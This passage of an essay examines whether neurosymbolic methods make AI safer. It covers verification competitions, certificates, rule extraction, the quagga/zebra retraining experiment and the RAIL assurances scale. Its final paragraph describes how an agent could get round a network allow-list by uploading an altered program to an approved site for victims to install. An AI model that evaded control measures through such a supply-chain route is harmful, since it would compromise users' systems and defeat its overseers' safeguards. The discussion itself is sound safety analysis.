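The verification tool can still make errors, and a good competition score does not prove that it is correct. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

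A better safeguard is for the tool to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For example, x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 cannot all be true, because adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 2. Certificates for the tool Marabou contain instructions for combining inequalities like this in every case of its search. Komendantskaya reports that researchers have written a checker for these certificates in the theorem prover Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic, and have proved the checker correct. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues hope it eventually will.

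### Properties of symbols and properties of the world

Even a perfect certificate proves only the formula that people wrote down. Platzer gives the example (rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain, which means that if rain makes the road wet and the road is not wet, it isn't raining. The inference is valid whatever "rain" and "wet" mean, but logic cannot establish from a camera image that the road is dry.

The same applies to a symbolic link. The statement "If the potential for 'pedestrian' is above 0.5, the target speed is 0" refers only to numbers inside the system, so a verification tool can prove it. "If there is a pedestrian, the car stops" also requires correct grounding. Proving it would take a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Proofs that small changes to a photo don't change the classifier's answer cover only images close to that photo, and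 the answer can be just as stable when it is wrong.

The crosswind proof avoids this problem by assuming that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. If fog causes a single error of 1, the bound on the car's next position rises from 3 to 4.5. If the error also pushes the reading above 3.25, the contract no longer limits what the network does. Engineers have to establish the 0.25 limit by measuring the sensor's error.

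One of the competition's benchmarks links two networks to bring the property being checked closer to a claim about the real road. The first network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The second estimates the distance from the image. A tool can then check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance across a whole range of distances and surroundings. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Each proof covers every image the first network can generate from the inputs checked, but if that network never learned to generate fog, the proof does not cover a real camera in fog.

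## What do advocates promise for safety, and what supports it?

When d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay introduced fibred networks in 2004, they claimed that these networks were more expressive but made no claim about safety. d'Avila Garcez also made none when applying fibring to legal arguments that year. El Harzli and colleagues come closest, hoping that fibring will help people interpret and verify neural networks. They point out that engineers already verify systems with temporal logic, a kind of modal logic, but they leave both interpretation and verification for future work. Nobody seems to have published a claim that fibring itself makes AI safer.

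Advocates' safety promises are about neurosymbolic AI in general. In his December 2025 article, d'Avila Garcez writes that the field has to achieve "safety via verifiable descriptions of network modules". He doesn't mention fibring there, although a fibred network does consist of modules. One of his main worries is that language models acting as agents run code whose consequences nobody has worked out.

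Companies make similar promises. In AI Magazine (2026), the head of a team at Hitachi describes formal logic as a "safety harness" that checks a generative model's decisions before a machine carries them out. This description comes from the product's vendor and is not a test of the product.

*Modal Logical Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that is closer to fibring but does not use it. The method also combines neural networks with accessibility relations between worlds. Its authors see the unpredictability of current models as a barrier to using them where safety is critical. They report that enforcing or learning the accessibility relation made systems more consistent and easier to interpret, including in an experiment on deception in negotiations.

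### Extracting rules and training them back in

d'Avila Garcez expects safety to come from what he calls the neurosymbolic cycle. Developers would repeat it many times while they train a network.

1. They extract rules from the partly trained network.
2. They reason formally about these rules, for example to find contradictions or answer "what if" questions.
3. They train the corrected rules back into the network, ideally making it smaller.
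4. They train the network on more data and start again.

One way to extract rules is to collect the network's answers to many inputs and train a decision tree to give the same answers. Each path through the tree is then a rule. Suppose a bank does this with a network that decides on loans, and finds that the network accepts men with medium risk but rejects women with medium risk. This breaks a requirement from Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*:

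∀x, y: Risk(x) = Risk(y) → (G(x) ↔ G(y)).

Here G(x) means that the network gives applicant x a certain outcome, so the formula requires the same outcome for any two applicants with the same risk. The bank can find the violation by reading two paths of the tree instead of thousands of applications. It can then add the requirement to the training loss and continue training.

Conclusions from the second step apply to the network only as far as the rules' fidelity allows. At 95% fidelity, the rules and the network give different answers in 50 of 1,000 cases. How much this matters depends on which cases they are. If 20 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the 50 could include all of them or none.

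| Where the 50 disagreements are | Agreement in 980 routine cases | Agreement in 20 dangerous cases | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 931 | 19 | 95% |
| Concentrated in the dangerous cases | 950 | 0 | 95% |

The second row is quite plausible, because a small decision tree built to match the network in as many cases as possible gains little from an extra branch for 20 rare ones. Reporting fidelity separately for dangerous cases would therefore be better, but it requires many examples of them. If the rules match the network in all of 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous cases, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. That estimate applies only to situations like those in the sample.

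Rules with high fidelity can still be wrong. If the bank's network discriminates against women, faithful rules have to include the discrimination, or the bank would not find it. Correcting the rules then lowers their fidelity until retraining changes the network to match.

If the bank retrains the network with the corrected rules as a soft constraint, the new network may still break them, so a proof about the rules doesn't carry over to it. The bank would have to measure fidelity again or verify the new network directly. If it used the rules instead of the network, the proof would apply, but the bank would lose any useful behaviour that the rules had failed to capture.

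d'Avila Garcez also wants data to be able to overrule the rules. That is sensible for "birds can fly", which has exceptions, but not for every safety requirement. If many drivers in the training data speed past schools, the network should not conclude that the speed limit was wrong. The cycle would need some rules that training can't revise. He acknowledges that repeating the cycle does not guarantee a better description of the real world.

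### Can it work for large networks?

For large language models, the cycle may fail at the first step, since d'Avila Garcez himself doubts that anyone can extract rules from a whole model of that size. He suggests extracting them from small parts of a network during training instead. He also thinks networks trained on both text and images are more promising, because one kind of data can help explain what the network has learned from the other.

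Small parts are easier to describe, but their errors can add up. Suppose a network has 20 parts and the rules for each part match that part's behavior 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the overall description wrong, the combined rules describe the whole network correctly only 82% of the time.

In a fibred network with the multiplication rule, a description of B would have to treat A's potential as another input. If the fibring function only selects between two settings, two ordinary descriptions of B and one of A are enough. A symbolic link would save some work because its designers have already stated what it means, but they would still have to extract rules from the networks it connects.

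Advocates also promise that extracted rules can go beyond the training data. A network might learn from pictures of digits that "greater than" works like "taller than" in the example with the towers: 9 is greater than 5 and 5 is greater than 2, so 9 is greater than 2. Once someone has extracted the general rule, people can apply it to numbers of any size. But the network itself may still fail on numbers unlike those it was trained on, and measuring fidelity on single digits would not reveal this.

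### Teaching a network that a quagga isn't a zebra

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried part of the cycle on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014 with roughly 7 million weights. They wanted to find out why it classified certain animals as zebras and then change its output.

They began with four concepts: stripes, dots, zigzags and equids (the horse family). For each concept, they collected 150 images that showed it and 150 that did not, and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose inputs are the activations inside a network. The probes did not change GoogLeNet, but they made it possible to write queries about its internal concepts in the logic of Logic Tensor Networks. One query was

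∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x).

It had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images, which the researchers took to mean that the network classifies any striped, horse-like animal as a zebra. They then tested a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, and the network classified it as a zebra too. To change this, they added a probe for black-and-white objects and a new rule:

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x).

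| Measurement | Before retraining | After five iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the new rule | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Network's score for "zebra" on the quagga picture | classified as a zebra | 0.08 |

After retraining, the network still recognised the quagga as a striped equid, with a score of 0.97. So the researchers had used a rule that people can read to change one conclusion without erasing the concepts behind it. This is an advantage over collecting more pictures, which may not teach the network the right distinction.

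These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. An "if … then" rule counts as true whenever its first part is false. Suppose that only 100 of the 3,000 images show striped equids, and that the network fails to classify 60 of these as zebras. The rule is still true for 2,940 images, so its average truth is 0.98. If the value of 0.09 is also an average, at least 91% of the images must have broken the new rule. That is possible only if nearly all of them showed brown-striped equids, so the result may come from very few pictures.

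Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also don't report how well the retrained network recognises ordinary zebras. Young zebras often have brown stripes, so the new rule could make the network misclassify them. The network's original classification was also arguably correct, because biologists consider the quagga a subspecies of the plains zebra. The method makes a network follow the user's rule but doesn't check whether the rule is good.

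The article's other evidence comes from earlier experiments on fairness, with data on income, credit risk and reoffending. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that adding logical constraints to the loss made the predictions fairer without making them less accurate, but the two researchers give no figures. One constraint requires the network to predict the same average default rate for women and men in the same risk class. A network that predicts default for three out of ten women and three out of ten men in a class meets this requirement, even if it picks the wrong three women.

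These tasks are a long way from current frontier models. A language model with a trillion weights is more than 100,000 times the size of GoogLeNet. Researchers can easily find 150 pictures of stripes, but to check an AI agent for deception, they would need examples that separate deception from honest mistakes, jokes and fiction, and a probe that still works when the agent deceives someone in a new way. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez leave language models for future work and say that fairness and explanations are not enough to align an AI system with human values.

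Independent tests would be particularly useful here. The article appeared in a journal whose editor-in-chief, according to City St George's, University of London, is d'Avila Garcez. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* that most earlier work had examined either a neural network alone or a whole deployed system, and that very few studies had examined the reliability of networks integrated with logical reasoning.

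Advocates have better evidence from control systems. For example, Platzer lists work on vehicles that follow a series of waypoints, in which researchers combined a neural network with proofs about the vehicle's movement. But these proofs start from a model of the vehicle that people wrote, so they avoid the bottleneck of extracting rules from a network.

### What counts as an assurance?

Advocates use "safe" for anything from a penalty in the training loss to a formal proof. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these apart. Its 17 authors, including d'Avila Garcez, wrote it for *Communications of the ACM* after a research seminar in November 2025. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and each is a scale for describing a system. The assurances scale has five positions.

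| Position | Meaning | A system that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Requires external validation | Training included no requirements | An ordinary image classifier |
| Relaxed constraints | Training penalises violations | Logic Tensor Networks |
| Mixed constraint handling | The system combines soft and hard constraints | A detector trained with a soft constraint and corrected by a solver |
| Verified ex-post | Someone proves a property after training | A network that has passed a verification tool |
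| Verified by design | The system's structure ensures the property | AlphaProof, whose finished proofs must pass Lean |

Designers have to specify what they are assuring before they can claim an assurance. For example, Chiatti and colleagues distinguish between never entering an unsafe state and reaching a desired state within a certain time. A parked car meets the first requirement but not the second. They also ask designers to consider how the four scales affect one another. Stronger assurances usually require more explicit reasoning, while purely symbolic representations can make learning less efficient.

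The scale helps compare claims, but it doesn't rank systems by safety. A network verified after training ranks higher than one with a hard constraint on its output, even though the proof may cover only a few photos and the constraint can never be broken. The scale also doesn't measure whether the requirement is important or correct. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that even assurances by design can fail if the designers misunderstood the structure they built in.

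A fibred network's place on this scale depends on how it was built and checked. An unchecked fibred network requires external validation, like any other network. If the fibring function selects among a few settings and engineers have proved the required property for each, the network is verified ex-post.

Chiatti and colleagues also describe how companies already combine networks with rules. Typical products connect several trained networks through ordinary code that contains logical requirements and expert knowledge. These products work without formal neurosymbolic methods, but errors can spread from one module to the next, and nothing guarantees how the whole system will behave. The authors call assurances the hardest of the four principles for such products. They hope to replace the connecting code with formal links that networks can learn through. The purpose of these links is close to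 that of a symbolic fibring function, but the authors report no experiment that compares the two approaches.

### Readable labels and goals that are hard to write down

Some people doubt that symbols make a system easier to understand. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* describes a causal model in which rain and a sprinkler can both make a pavement wet. The model seems clear because its parts have names. If we replace "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the calculations stay the same, but we no longer know what they are about. Finding out what a symbol stands for is then as hard as finding out what a neuron responds to. The names may even do harm, since they can make people think they understand a system when they don't.

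The argument is right about grounding, and it explains why reasoning shortcuts are so easy to miss. But it goes too far in treating the two kinds of system as equally hard to understand. As a reader pointed out in reply to the post, a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000. People would understand neither a model with a trillion parameters nor one with a quadrillion. A symbolic link with two settings is therefore easier to examine than a link with a thousand learned numbers, but this advantage could disappear if the symbolic part had to grow as large as a language model.

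Another objection is that people can't write down everything they want from an AI system. "Don't cause harm" can't be used as a formula until someone defines harm, and any definition will have exceptions. Chiatti and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that purely symbolic representations often have to be specified fully and by hand. But a rule can be useful without covering everything. "Never spend more than £100 without approval" is easy to formalise and would prevent some serious mistakes, even though it leaves out most of what the user cares about.

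Rules may also make a system less capable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, another forum post, argues that pushing a network only slightly towards a readable structure leaves it almost as messy as before, while pushing it hard makes it much less capable. By the post's estimate, useful amounts of sparsity, which means forcing most of a network's weights or activations to be zero, make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. A training run of 10 days would then take between 3 and 27 years on the same computers. According to the post, searching for symbolic programs would probably be worse still.

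This estimate does not apply to every symbolic method. DeepProbLog learned to add digits from far less data than an ordinary network, and the driving detectors became slightly more accurate when their outputs had to satisfy written requirements. In both cases, the tasks were narrow and people knew the right rules. Nobody has shown that written rules would make a general-purpose language model cheaper to train or more capable.

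The most direct objection comes from a commenter in the forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, who writes that no known neurosymbolic architecture is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but also calls the lack of alignment research on such systems a big mistake. Another commenter doubts that a safer design could overtake the large AI companies, and says its developers would have to show that it works, is safer and causes only modest delays, and then persuade those companies to adopt it.

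### Has scaling failed?

d'Avila Garcez thinks that the time is right for such a change. He writes that the "scale is all you need" approach "has failed", because larger language models have not become artificial general intelligence (AGI) and still make things up. If "failed" means that these models stopped improving at the abilities he cares about, the evidence is against him.

In his view, the best measure of AGI is how well a system adapts to something new after a few examples. The ARC-AGI benchmark tests a similar ability. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few examples of a pattern, which the solver has to apply to a new case. Early language models solved very few of these puzzles, but scores on the first versions later rose quickly. Gemini's gold-medal proofs also came before his article. In 2026, a verification tool came second in the VNN-COMP competition. Its developers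 had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

This doesn't prove that scale is enough. Companies also improve their models through reinforcement learning and by giving them more time to compute an answer. d'Avila Garcez counts this extra computation as a step towards neurosymbolic AI because it often involves searching through possible solutions. He also counts agents as neurosymbolic if they combine a network with programs that manipulate symbols. With definitions this broad, either side can claim the same result as a success. A fairer test would compare two systems that use the same amount of computation, only one of which contains explicit logical rules.

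His concern about reliability is harder to dismiss. Chiatti and colleagues also write that language models still make things up despite huge investments in alignment, but he is a co-author, so this is not independent support. In his own article, he cites 2024 experiments in which changing only how things were named had a large effect on how well language models reasoned. Formal logic doesn't have this weakness, because a valid inference stays valid whatever the names are. But the models in those experiments are now old, and newer ones may cope better with renaming.

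A symbolic rule could prevent some of an agent's failures even if the model stays unreliable. If separate software blocks every connection to a computer that is not on an approved list, the agent can't contact unlisted computers directly, however capable it is. A supply-chain attack can get around such a list because it reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent could upload an altered program to an approved website, and the victims would install it themselves. Blocking that as well would require a rule that separates harmful changes to a program from useful ones.
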